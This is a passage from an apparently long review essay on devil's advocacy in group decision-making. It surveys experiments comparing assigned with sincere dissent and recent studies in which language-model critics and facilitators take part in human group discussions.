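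Leadership is harder to assess. A leader can make people attend, protect a critic from retaliation and insist on an answer to an objection, and any of these could matter more than the choice between a critique and a counterplan. But the field cases with leaders also had experienced managers, real problems and outside consultants, so the effect of leadership cannot be separated from theirs. The experiments lacked leaders, except that at least some of Chanin's business-game teams had student presidents. A student president has no power over a teammate's career, though, and Chanin did not compare teams with and without one.

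A better test would take place inside organizations that already have plans to review. Researchers could randomly assign each plan to a devil's advocate, dialectical inquiry or a disciplined consensus meeting, with senior managers leading all three. They could then record which assumptions turned out to be false and whether the group had caught them. This would keep most of what Mitroff valued about fieldwork and add the comparison Cosier wanted.

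### How far to trust the averages

There seems to be no newer meta-analysis of these experiments and no large replication of the original ones. Fjermestad's review still devotes a section to Schwenk's 1990 results, almost thirty years after they were published. In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart systematically reviewed research on 12 techniques for intelligence analysts and found moderate to strong evidence for three of them, including devil's advocacy. This is encouraging, but such a broad review does not replace an up-to-date estimate of how much devil's advocacy helps compared with consensus.

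There is much more research on team conflict in general. *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) combined 116 studies covering 8,880 groups, and *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025) is an updated meta-analysis on conflict and team performance. But a link between conflict and performance does not show what happens when an organizer assigns somebody to object. The link can also run in either direction, because teams that are doing badly may start to argue.

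Publication bias could inflate the results for assigned opposition. Suppose a critique's true effect is 0.2. In an experiment with 20 people per condition, an effect usually has to reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant, so if journals accepted only significant benefits, every published effect would be more than three times too large. The journals were not that strict, and published, for example, Cosier's 1980 finding of no overall difference between the two methods. Each side in the debate also had an interest in publishing results that counted against the other.

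Still, a meta-analyst who searched only journals would miss some null results and overestimate the benefits. For example, in the doctoral dissertation *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies*, Robertson (2002) randomly assigned 72 undergraduates to groups of six that used dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or unstructured consensus, while 36 trained observers watched the discussions. Robertson found no significant difference in decision quality, disagreement about ideas, emotional conflict or commitment to the decision.

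Robertson had only four groups per method, too few to detect a moderate difference, so the null result is not strong evidence that the methods are useless. Commitment was somewhat higher in the conflict groups, contrary to the common finding that opposition reduces acceptance, but the difference could easily be chance. Results like these are most useful in a meta-analysis, where they add a little evidence whether or not they are significant.

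Pooling doesn't correct errors that experiments share. Schwenk, Cosier and their colleagues ran many of the early experiments, often with similar prediction tasks, and Fjermestad's references include nearly twenty works that Schwenk wrote or co-wrote. Schwenk also did the meta-analyses, which isn't improper but means that his choices influenced both the data and the summary. If every experiment used a prediction task that favored critiques by 0.2 standard deviations, the average would be 0.2 too high however many experiments were pooled, and adding more would only make the estimate look more precise. The business games have a similar problem because Chanin's circle ran most of them.

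An average can also hide opposite effects on different tasks. Tung and Quaddus cite a 1993 experiment by Murrell, Stewart and Engel that compared devil's advocacy with consensus on three kinds of task. Devil's advocacy improved decisions on disjunctive tasks, where a group succeeds if it recognizes its best member's answer. It worsened results on additive tasks, where everyone's contributions add up, and had no effect on conjunctive tasks, where the weakest member limits the group. If the first two effects were equally large, the average across the three would be zero. Deciding whether to approve a plan with one fatal flaw resembles a disjunctive task, since one person who spots the flaw may be enough, provided the others recognize that she is right. Listing as many uses as possible for a new warehouse is closer to an additive task, and a critic may only slow people down.

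## Experiments comparing assigned dissenters with sincere ones

A person who finds a fatal flaw in a plan helps her group only if the others take her seriously. The management experiments studied only assigned critics, so they could not show whether people take them as seriously as sincere ones. Social psychologists began comparing the two directly in the late 1990s.

### The same arguments as an opinion and as a role

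Charlan Nemeth had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years when she and three graduate students at Berkeley began the first of these experiments in 1998. They published it in 2001. By Nemeth's account in Spirituality & Health, participants sat at a table in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They discussed a personal injury case and had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight options that rose in steps of $75,000 to "over $525,000." Everyone initially favored less than $150,000, as Nemeth expected from pretests.

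The computer supplied all the comments that a participant read. On the first ballot, she learned that two of the others shared her preference for low compensation. The researchers varied only what she learned about the remaining member, person B:

- B also favored low compensation.
- B favored high compensation and argued for it.
- B made exactly the same arguments for high compensation, but because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

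Afterward, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts and separated a participant's own ideas from paraphrases of what she had read. They also recorded whether the thoughts favored her original position or considered both sides.

People who faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, and their thoughts were balanced between the two sides. People who faced a devil's advocate showed bolstering, meaning that they had more thoughts in support of their original position than those who faced a sincere dissenter.

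Since B's words were the same in both cases, a sincere dissenter's greater skill or passion cannot explain the difference. But the experiment measured thoughts rather than decisions, and compensation for pain has no correct amount by which to judge a decision. Nemeth also reports the direction of the differences but not their size. She concludes that a devil's advocate has the opposite of the intended effect, but her bolstering result compares the devil's advocate only with sincere dissent. Showing that the devil's advocate backfired would require a comparison with the condition in which B agreed with everyone.

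The finding still influenced what business schools taught. When Nemeth presented it at a conference, Dorothy Leonard of Harvard Business School said she had recommended devil's advocacy to executives for years, and she soon changed her teaching and books.

One possible explanation for the result was that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with groups of four that discussed a management problem for eight rounds by computer. The dissenter was the experimenters' accomplice, who typed the same prewritten comments in every condition. The conditions differed in what the other members knew about her:

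| Condition | Had the experimenter asked her to argue this side? | What the others knew about her own view |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere dissent | No | She believed what she argued |
| Devil's advocate, view unknown | Yes | Nothing |
| Devil's advocate, opposite view | Yes | She agreed with the majority |
| Devil's advocate, same view | Yes | She believed what she argued |

The participants then wrote as many solutions to the problem as they could, and the researchers scored the solutions for number and quality. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and to more creative ones on a measure that combined number and quality. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ significantly from one another on any measure.

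The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where the devil's advocate believed what she was saying, everyone knew it, and she used the sincere dissenter's exact words. Asking her to play the role was apparently enough to remove the benefit of dissent. Nemeth suggests that role-playing shows none of the courage of real dissent, and that people engage less with someone who is acting because they have no hope of changing her mind.

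Nemeth's experiment found an advantage for sincere dissent over the three devil's advocates, but no difference among the three. The second finding is weaker evidence, because an experiment can miss a moderate difference. The experiment also cannot show that a devil's advocate is useless, because all four conditions included a dissenter.

In both experiments, the sincere dissenter always spoke up. But employees often keep their doubts to themselves, so a manager may have to choose between an assigned objection and none.

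### When discounting an assigned critic is reasonable

If people object only when they believe something is wrong, the fact that they object is evidence in itself. Suppose 20 percent of arguments contain a serious flaw, and a sincere critic objects to 75 percent of the flawed arguments and 20 percent of the sound ones. The chance that an argument is flawed, given that she has objected to it, is:

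(0.20 × 0.75) ÷ (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.15 ÷ 0.31, or about 48 percent

A sincere critic's silence is also evidence, because if she doesn't object, the chance of a flaw falls from 20 percent to about 7 percent. If an assigned critic objects to everything, the chance stays at 20 percent after she speaks. Israeli commanders learned little from a permanent contrarian's warnings for the same reason.

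But this calculation uses only the fact that she objected. Listeners can also check what she said. Suppose that when they investigate an objection, they find a real flaw in 70 percent of the flawed arguments and wrongly think they have found one in 5 percent of the sound arguments. Out of 1,000 arguments, 200 of them flawed, the two critics would have these results:

| | Sincere critic | Assigned critic who always objects |
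|---|---|---|
| Objections to investigate | 310 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a flaw before investigation | 48% | 20% |
| Real flaws found | 105 | 140 |
| Sound arguments wrongly rejected | 8 | 40 |
| Chance of a flaw when the investigation finds one | 93% | 78% |

The assigned critic uncovers more flaws because she also objects to the 50 flawed arguments that the sincere critic accepts. But her listeners have to investigate more than three times as often, and they wrongly reject five times as many sound arguments. That could be worthwhile if a flaw would cost millions and an investigation takes an hour, but not if a flaw would cost little and an investigation is expensive.

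These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that both critics are equally good at pointing to the real flaw. A critic who must object to everything may choose whatever is easiest to criticize, as the garden-center chain's finance head might do with the customer survey. Listeners would then investigate the wrong thing and find nothing. They can therefore reasonably conclude nothing from the mere fact that an assigned critic has objected, but it would be a mistake to dismiss an objection that is easy to check and would be serious if true.

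This reasoning does not fully explain Nemeth's second experiment. If listeners discounted the devil's advocate only because her role hid her opinion, they should have taken her more seriously when they knew she believed what she was arguing. The role might still have hidden how strongly she believed it, since arguing alone for eight rounds shows less conviction when the experimenter has asked for it. But that seems a small reason for the benefit to disappear completely. The listeners were probably reacting partly to the label, which had no bearing on whether her arguments were right.

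### Real disagreement and devil's advocacy in the same groups

Nemeth's dissenters followed a script, whereas Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organizations in real three-person groups. In some groups, all three members had individually chosen the same alternative. In others, two favored one alternative and the third favored another. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy, so the researchers could separate the effects of real disagreement from those of an assigned role.

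They measured whether groups looked mainly for information that supported the alternative they already favored. If the managers of the garden-center chain wanted to ship plants, for example, a one-sided search would mean asking for more evidence of customer demand but not asking how many parcels arrive damaged. Such a group can study a lot of evidence without finding anything that would change its mind.

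In the 2002 experiment, real disagreement was more effective than devil's advocacy at preventing one-sided searches, though devil's advocacy seems to have helped somewhat. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), two of whom had worked on the experiment, reviewed earlier research in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* and listed it among those in which such techniques had improved how groups decide. The experiment therefore does not support the claim that devil's advocacy does nothing.

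Confidence was an important part of the explanation. People who learn that a colleague studied the same problem and reached a different conclusion have a reason to be less sure of their own, which gives them more reason to look for opposing evidence. A devil's advocate in a group where everyone agrees provides no such reason, because her colleagues know she agreed with them until she received the role.

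The experiment did not isolate the effect of sincerity as cleanly as Nemeth's did. A member who really preferred another alternative had presumably noticed something in its favor, while the devil's advocate had to look for objections to the alternative she preferred herself. The real minority may therefore have had better arguments as well as more credibility.

*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports an experiment on the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed three-person groups whose members either agreed or disagreed, and assigned a devil's advocate in some groups of each kind. Over several decisions, escalation was lower in the groups that had both real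 disagreement and a devil's advocate.

The assigned devil's advocate helped in groups that already disagreed, possibly because the procedure made a minority's doubts a normal part of the discussion, so the majority could not simply outvote them. If so, the method is least likely to work when a manager appoints a devil's advocate because nobody disagrees.

Less escalation is also not always better. Suppose the garden-center chain has already spent $400,000 on its warehouse and is losing $150,000 a year on dead plants. If insulated boxes would prevent the losses for $50,000 a year, spending more on the failing plan is sensible. The managers should ignore the $400,000, which they cannot recover, and compare the future costs and benefits of continuing with those of stopping. If a devil's advocate convinced them to abandon the project, a measure of escalation alone would not show whether that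 was a mistake.

### Separating sincerity from information

A sincere dissenter may help because she disagrees, or because she knows something the others don't. Researchers can separate these two explanations with hidden profiles, where members have to pool their separate facts. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) compared 135 groups of three students, each of which chose a long-distance pilot for an airline.

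Each of the four candidates had ten attributes, such as being able to concentrate for long periods or having a reputation as a know-it-all. Candidate C was the best, but no member could see this from the facts she received:

| Candidate | All the facts | What each member saw |
|---|---|---|
| C | 7 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| A, B and D | 4 good, 6 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

In pretests, 87 percent of students given all the facts chose C, compared with 11 percent of those given only one member's share. The researchers asked participants for their individual choices before grouping them, which let them vary who disagreed with whom while keeping the distribution of facts the same. Dissenters in this experiment sincerely held their views but had no more information than anyone else.

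| Members' choices before discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All chose the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody chose C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one member chose C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All members had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The second row supports Nemeth's claim that a dissenter can help even when she is wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 percent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for groups that agreed. In one of the unanimous groups, the members told each other whom they preferred, chose that person and discussed no facts. Members brought up more of C's good points in the longer discussions, which accounted for the higher success rate.

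Having a member who was right helped groups more than disagreement alone. The success rate rose by 19 percentage points when members disagreed, and by another 36 when one of them favored C. The first increase is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 35 points. It would not have been statistically significant if just one of the twelve successful groups had chosen someone else. The second increase is clearer, but the researchers could not assign people to favor C completely at random. People who liked C on the basis of so little evidence may have been unusually perceptive or persuasive.

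An earlier hidden-profile experiment by Stasser and Titus (1985) had found no benefit from disagreement. Groups that were supposed to disagree chose the best option 12 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for groups that were supposed to agree. But that study tried to create disagreement by giving members different facts, and at most 15 of its 57 groups ended up with the intended pattern of opinions. The 2006 experiment was a better test because it used people's actual choices.

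The experiment had no assigned critic, so it cannot show that one would have failed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues called for research on substitutes for real disagreement. They noted that an organization can choose committee members for their differing opinions only if it knows those opinions in advance and can change the membership. A board that makes many decisions over several years usually has to keep the members it has.

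Greitemeyer and colleagues tested one such substitute in 28 groups of three students. Each group decided which apartment to rent, where to open a sports store, whom to hire as a manager and whom to appoint as a professor. Half the groups used an advocacy procedure, in which each member argued for one of the three alternatives for three minutes, regardless of personal opinion. The members then swapped alternatives twice, so that everyone argued for all three. After these nine minutes, they had four more to talk freely and decide. The other groups could use their 13 minutes as they liked.

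Advocacy groups mentioned 44 percent of the facts that only one member had, compared with 38 percent in the free discussions. They improved with practice, and their advantage in mentioning these facts grew from 0.16 standard deviations on the first decision to 1.15 on the fourth.

Yet the advocacy groups did not make significantly better decisions. The first three decisions were hidden profiles, and all the groups together solved only 7 percent of them, well below the 33 percent expected from choosing at random. No group chose the best option unless at least one member had preferred it from the start. In 74 of the 81 cases where members' initial preferences allowed a prediction, the group chose the option that most or all members had preferred before the discussion.

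The experiment had only about a 50 percent chance of detecting a moderate improvement. But a lack of discussion cannot fully explain so many bad decisions. In earlier work that Greitemeyer and colleagues describe, people formed a preference from incomplete facts and then read a transcript in which a fictitious group discussed all the facts. Most kept their original, inferior choice, and they rated facts supporting it as more credible and important than facts against it. People who had formed no preference before reading the transcript mostly chose correctly.

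Klocke (2007) similarly found that training that warned groups about biases led them to discuss more information but did not improve their decisions. Real disagreement led members to evaluate information with less bias, and it improved decisions in groups that had received no training. This suggests that sincere dissent helps partly by changing how much weight people give to unwelcome facts, which a procedure for exchanging facts may not do.

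On the fourth decision, the facts that each member saw already favored the best option, and 89 percent of all the groups chose it. An artificial argument could have led the advocacy groups away from that option, but they did not do significantly worse than the others.

*Uncovering hidden profiles* offers more support for assigned dissent, since teams with a devil's advocate outperformed teams in free discussion. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon used a murder mystery from Stasser's research, in which team members hold different clues and can identify the killer only by combining them. Roberto writes in *Devil's Advocates* (2012) that the devil's advocate was told to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage the others to think differently.

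Several differences between the two experiments could explain why only the murder-mystery teams made better decisions. Their devil's advocates asked questions, while Greitemeyer's participants argued for alternatives. A single fact can also settle a murder mystery. A team can't easily discount a clue that clears a suspect, but a hiring committee can decide that a candidate's unpleasant manner doesn't matter much. *Uncovering hidden profiles* suggests that devil's advocacy may help less when members' initial information points more strongly to the wrong answer, as it did in Greitemeyer's tasks.

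Nobody knows which of these differences mattered, partly because the researchers did not observe what the devil's advocates did. Roberto acknowledged this when a reader asked about the advocates' methods, but added that in his other research, devil's advocates were more effective when they encouraged people to explore new options than when they only criticized existing ideas. Because the devil's advocacy teams had more personal conflict, Waddell and colleagues recommend the method only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking and constructive conflict, although other teams probably need it more.

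### Is assigned dissent a ritual?

Bolstering, in which people rehearse arguments for their own side, is the best experimental evidence for Alexander George's worry that a tame dissenter can be worse than none. If an assigned critic prompts bolstering, people may end up with more reasons for a bad plan than they had before the meeting. Greitemeyer's groups show that a procedure can also look successful because more people discuss more facts, even though the original majority still gets its way.

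The claim that devil's advocacy fails, however, depends heavily on comparing it with sincere dissent. The comparison with no challenge gives a more mixed picture:

| Experiment | What it measured | Assigned dissent compared with no challenge | Sincere dissent compared with assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemeth's first, 2001 | Thoughts about the case | No benefit reported | Better |
| Nemeth and colleagues | Solutions to a problem | Not part of the reported comparison | Better |
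| *Productive conflict in group decision making* | One-sided search | Probably some benefit | Better |
| Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2009 | Escalation | Benefit alongside real disagreement | Worked together |
| Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2006 | Facts discussed and decisions | More facts, no better decisions | Not tested |
| *Uncovering hidden profiles* | Decisions | Better decisions, more personal conflict | Not tested |

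De Dreu and Weingart report that Schwenk's second meta-analysis also favored devil's advocacy over no challenge. The book extract in Business Standard is fair in describing research on small groups as offering "mixed support" and in saying that assigned critics help a group far less than authentic dissenters do, though assigned critics may still be useful.

The philosopher Agnes Callard defends the role on different grounds in *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*. Some decisions, such as whether to punish someone or venerate a saint, require a group to understand and stand behind its own judgment. Callard argues that methods that avoid bias by avoiding shared deliberation don't help a group do this, even if they produce the correct answer. A devil's advocate protects the deliberation from inside, because she is "in the group but not of it." Experiments on accuracy don't refute this argument,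 since it concerns how a group comes to own its conclusion. But bolstering is still a problem for it, because a group that has only collected more arguments for its first opinion has not deliberated much, however sincerely it endorses the result.

Taken together, the experiments suggest that an assigned critic is more likely to help under these conditions:

- Nobody would otherwise object. If a colleague already has doubts and is willing to voice them, asking for those doubts is better than assigning someone to invent others.
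- The group is not already unanimous. The devil's advocate reduced escalation in groups with real disagreement, and Greitemeyer's unanimous groups almost always kept their first choice.
- Listeners can check the objection. A clue that clears a murder suspect remains useful even if the person who brings it up is playing a role, whereas an argument about the value of pain and suffering is easy to dismiss.
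- The critic's job includes bringing out facts. The extract in Business Standard reasons that hidden profiles are much less likely to stay hidden if a devil's advocate has instructions to disclose what she knows, even when it contradicts the apparent consensus.
- People have time to prepare and practice. Greitemeyer's groups exchanged more of their private facts by the fourth decision.

Nemeth makes an exception for assigned dissenters who prepare seriously. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an exercise in which people spend several days writing pages about why a decision is wrong, then answer questions about what they wrote. She thinks this is about as close to authentic dissent as an organization can get without a sincere dissenter. The dissent is still assigned, so her objection seems to be mainly to quick,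 half-hearted role-playing. Participants in her two experiments had no chance to prepare this way.

An organization can also invite a sincere critic from outside. When the Catholic Church was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it asked the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church listened, decided that his argument was irrelevant and went ahead. Nemeth treats this as authentic dissent and suspects that it led to better scrutiny of the evidence, though she cannot test this. In her second experiment, however, asking a dissenter to argue for a position she already held removed the benefit. The Church wanted Hitchens's own opinion, while the experimenters told the group that their dissenter was playing devil's advocate. A manager who knows that an employee has doubts may therefore do better to ask what she thinks than to appoint her devil's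 advocate.

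## Experiments with AI devil's advocates in human groups

An organization can assign the role of devil's advocate to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead of an employee. The model can be instructed to look for faults in a proposal and post them in the group's discussion. Unlike an employee, it has no career or friendships to put at risk by criticizing. But people may dismiss its objections for the same reasons they dismiss those of humans assigned to disagree.

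### Attacking the adviser or the majority

An early test used two AI systems, one to give advice and one to object. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 350 people in 120 groups of two or three predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each of eight defendants, members read a short profile, made their own predictions, saw the AI adviser's prediction and discussed the case by text chat. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision.

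The researchers deliberately gave the adviser a flaw by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult crimes from the real court records used to train it. In the experiment's pool of cases, its output was correct for 37.5 percent of defendants like these and 62.5 percent of the others. Groups had practiced only on the kinds of defendants represented in its training data, so they had no warning of the weakness. This put them at risk of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Groups that distrusted the adviser too much risked under-reliance, which means rejecting its output when it is right.

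The critic ran on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, and came in four versions. It attacked either the adviser's prediction or the one most members had made at the start, and it either posted three short criticisms when the discussion opened or took part throughout. After each message, the interactive critic checked whether the writer was analyzing the case and whether the analysis supported the prediction it had to oppose. If so, it challenged the reasoning in a sentence or two. Some groups had no critic.

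Of the four versions of the critic, only the interactive one that criticized the adviser raised accuracy significantly compared with no critic (p = 0.047). The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is probably five to seven percentage points for a yes-or-no prediction. The result is encouraging but needs replication, because testing four versions gave roughly a one in six chance that at least one would reach significance by luck.

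No version significantly reduced over-reliance, the main problem the critics were meant to fix. Accuracy improved mostly for the kinds of defendants the adviser had learned about. The one-time critic of the adviser may have made groups more willing to accept the adviser's correct predictions, though this result fell short of significance (p = 0.062). If the effect is real, people may have responded to the criticism by finding more reasons to agree with the adviser, a form of bolstering that does no harm when the original view is right.

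The adviser was correct in about 56 percent of cases on average, so the critic that opposed it argued for the wrong answer more often than the right one. A group that always sided with the critic would have been right only 44 percent of the time. Any benefit must therefore have come from the discussion the critic provoked. Groups with the interactive version wrote about 200 more words than groups without a critic. The interactive critic also did things nobody had programmed it to do, such as inviting particular members to give their opinions and correcting people who had misread the profile, so any benefit may not be due to its objections alone.

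The critic's target may matter, but the evidence is weak. Groups did slightly better when the critic attacked the adviser than when it attacked the majority (p = 0.064). Chiang and colleagues suggest that attacking the majority's opinion may have made people less confident and less willing to talk. People may also find it easier to reconsider a machine's prediction than their own. But only 17 groups faced the interactive critic that attacked the majority, while 28 faced the one that attacked the adviser. And whenever most members already agreed with the adviser, both critics attacked the same prediction.

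The most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for groups whose critic challenged the adviser only once. They also found their teammates' information less useful than groups without a critic did (3.8 against 4.4). The researchers attribute this to the discomfort of constant argument. Members may instead have learned how uncertain their predictions were, which would make the lower ratings more realistic.

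### Choosing when to object

People soon tire of a critic that responds to everything. Some of Chiang's participants made fun of the interactive critic for repeating itself, or decided to ignore it. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) built a system designed to comment only when that would help. They tested it on 138 groups of three, which had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job.

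The task was a hidden profile. Each candidate had ten ratings, and participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone saw four of the ten, and each member also saw two that the others did not:

| Candidate | Exceptional ratings in total | Seen by member 1 | Seen by member 2 | Seen by member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
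| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Each member therefore had reason to prefer a different candidate, and only one had reason to prefer the right one, A. The groups talked by text chat for at least five minutes, then the members voted separately. They earned a bonus if all three chose A.

The system ran on GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, and decided when to speak as follows:

1. Every ten seconds, it checked the chat for new messages.
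2. When it found one, it scored three possible actions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment. The actions were summarizing the discussion, nudging a quiet member and playing devil's advocate.
3. If the highest score was above 70, it wrote a message of that type.
4. Before posting, it checked the chat again. If anyone had written something in the meantime, it dropped the message and started over.

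The score for devil's advocacy rose when members agreed quickly without considering alternatives or raising objections, and fell when they were already disagreeing, the discussion had just begun, or the system had recently challenged them. In a devil's advocate message, the system named the group's emerging choice and made a case for another candidate. Its only information about the candidates' ratings came from what members wrote, and it was not given the best candidate's identity.

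In some groups the system wrote to each member privately, and in others it posted to everyone:

| Condition | Groups that unanimously chose A | Participants who received a devil's advocate message | Average number of privately held ratings of A that members shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | None | 1.7 |
| Private messages | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 56% | 1.9 |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 76% | 2.3 |

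The improvement of 24 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 41 points. This is much better evidence than Chiang's that an AI system can help a group decide correctly. But it does not show that devil's advocacy helped, because the system also summarized and nudged. Nearly every participant received a summary, so the summaries alone could account for the whole gain.

Devil's advocacy reached more people when the system posted to the whole group than when it sent private messages, but accuracy was the same. This comparison can't show whether devil's advocacy affects accuracy, because public and private messages also differ in ways other than reach. Comparing groups that received an objection with groups that did not wouldn't show this either, because the system objected mainly to groups that agreed too quickly, and those groups might have done badly anyway. A better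 test would randomize whether the system posts an objection or stays silent each time it judges one useful.

The system had another advantage over a critic in an ordinary meeting because its instructions listed the categories on which each member held private information, such as teaching or funding, though not the ratings themselves. It could therefore direct questions to the members who had the relevant information. In Stasser's 1995 study, labeling members as experts had helped groups bring out private facts without a critic.

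Some of the gain may also come from more agreement rather than better judgment. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A. Groups with AI help were much more likely to vote unanimously, and they wrote nearly 60 percent more messages agreeing with a choice. Córdova and colleagues counted how many members of each group had seen enough ratings to identify A as the best candidate. Among groups where at most one member had, 25 of 56 with AI help still chose A unanimously, compared with 6 of 28 without it. Perhaps the others trusted the member who knew, but groups that agree without good evidence will sometimes choose the right candidate by luck, and more agreement will produce more of these lucky successes.

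The researchers excluded 48 other groups, mostly because a member did not cast a final vote. If the AI's messages affected who stayed to the end, these exclusions could have biased the comparison in either direction.

Quick agreement is a reasonable cue to object in this task, where most unaided groups failed. It would work less well where groups are usually right, because people also agree quickly when the answer is obvious. Suppose an objection leads groups to correct 30 percent of their wrong choices and abandon 10 percent of their right ones. If 67 of 100 groups are about to choose wrongly, objecting to all 100 would correct about 20 wrong choices and reverse about 3 right ones. If only 10 are about to choose wrongly, it would correct 3 and reverse 9.

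### More facts without better decisions

A larger experiment found that AI facilitation got more facts into the discussion but did not improve the final choice. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host an international sporting event. Some groups had an AI facilitator, run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Its job was to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to track the pros and cons, and it did not play devil's advocate. Other groups had a human facilitator without special training, a single written reminder to share information, or no help.

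Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without help. They did not write more messages, so they were using their messages to share more information. The researchers also calculated which city each group would have chosen if it had simply subtracted the bad points it mentioned from the good ones:

| Help | Groups in which every member added a new fact | Groups whose own facts favored the best city | Groups that chose the best city |
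|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Written reminder | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

The differences in the last two columns were not significant, but the gap between those columns is large, especially with the AI facilitator. The facts on the screen favored the best city in 63 percent of these groups, yet only 23 percent chose it. Greitemeyer's advocacy groups had the same problem.

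The experiment was also large enough to show that AI facilitation almost certainly did not produce a gain in this task like the 24 percentage points that Córdova and colleagues found. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between AI facilitation and no help runs from about 23 points worse to 6 points better.

Only Córdova's system used devil's advocacy, but the experiments differed in many other ways that could also explain the contrast. In Alsobay and colleagues' task, every member's information favored the same wrong city, whereas Córdova's groups began with reasons to disagree and one member who had reason to prefer the right candidate. Schulz-Hardt's experiment with pilots showed that such a task is much harder when everyone starts with the same wrong choice. Córdova's participants also had a simple rule for identifying the best candidate and a bonus for finding it, while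 Alsobay's received a flat fee and had to decide for themselves how much each fact mattered. Finally, Córdova's system used a newer model and intervened only at selected moments.

The effect of an AI devil's advocate therefore remains least certain in groups whose members all favor the same bad option, which seem to need an assigned critic most. Córdova and colleagues suggest giving members the same wrong preference as a harder test of their system. Running that test with and without the devil's advocate messages would show whether an AI objection can replace the sincere disagreement that such groups lack.

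### When the dissenter has less power

Members had equal standing in these experiments, but at work the person with doubts is often junior to the people who like the plan. Lee, Hwang and colleagues recreated this situation in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), with 24 groups of four people in South Korea. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior," who believed that part of the payment depended on the seniors' evaluation.

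The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The researchers gave seniors reasons to prefer the safe option and juniors reasons to prefer a bold one. Each group made one decision without AI and the other with an AI critic, which posted a counterargument after about every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In half the groups, the junior could also send the critic private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this feature, so they could not tell when the AI was relaying the junior's point.

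The two forms of support had very different effects on the juniors, whose average ratings on seven-point scales were:

| Junior's rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (how safe it felt to disagree) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

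AI counterarguments made juniors more satisfied. Interviews suggest possible reasons, as one junior felt less conspicuous because somebody else was also disagreeing, and another thought the AI made the atmosphere more fluid. However, juniors did not feel significantly safer about disagreeing themselves.

In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, which describes the system but reports no experiment, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) expected that letting juniors dissent privately through the AI would increase psychological safety. In the experiment, psychological safety instead fell sharply. Some juniors watched the seniors unknowingly dismiss their idea. Juniors also had to follow the discussion while writing to the AI, and wait for its next turn before their point appeared. The payment scheme may have added to the drop, since a junior could not earn credit with the seniors for a good argument that the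 AI seemed to have made.

The relay increased participation by one measure, the amount juniors typed. They averaged about 709 characters, compared with 578 without AI, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Juniors did not send more messages. Only twelve juniors received each form of support, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

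*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI critic raised both juniors' and seniors' satisfaction in 12 groups. These are probably the same 12 groups as in the 2026 paper, because the juniors' average safety rating with the AI and its standard deviation are identical in both papers, and some of the interview quotations are nearly identical. If so, neither paper is an independent replication of the other.

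### Whether AI removes the social cost of dissent

An AI critic spares group members the social risk of playing devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues give this as a reason for using one, citing research in which people who took the role worried about whether the group would accept them. A language model has no standing in the group to lose, and it won't be a resentful colleague afterward.

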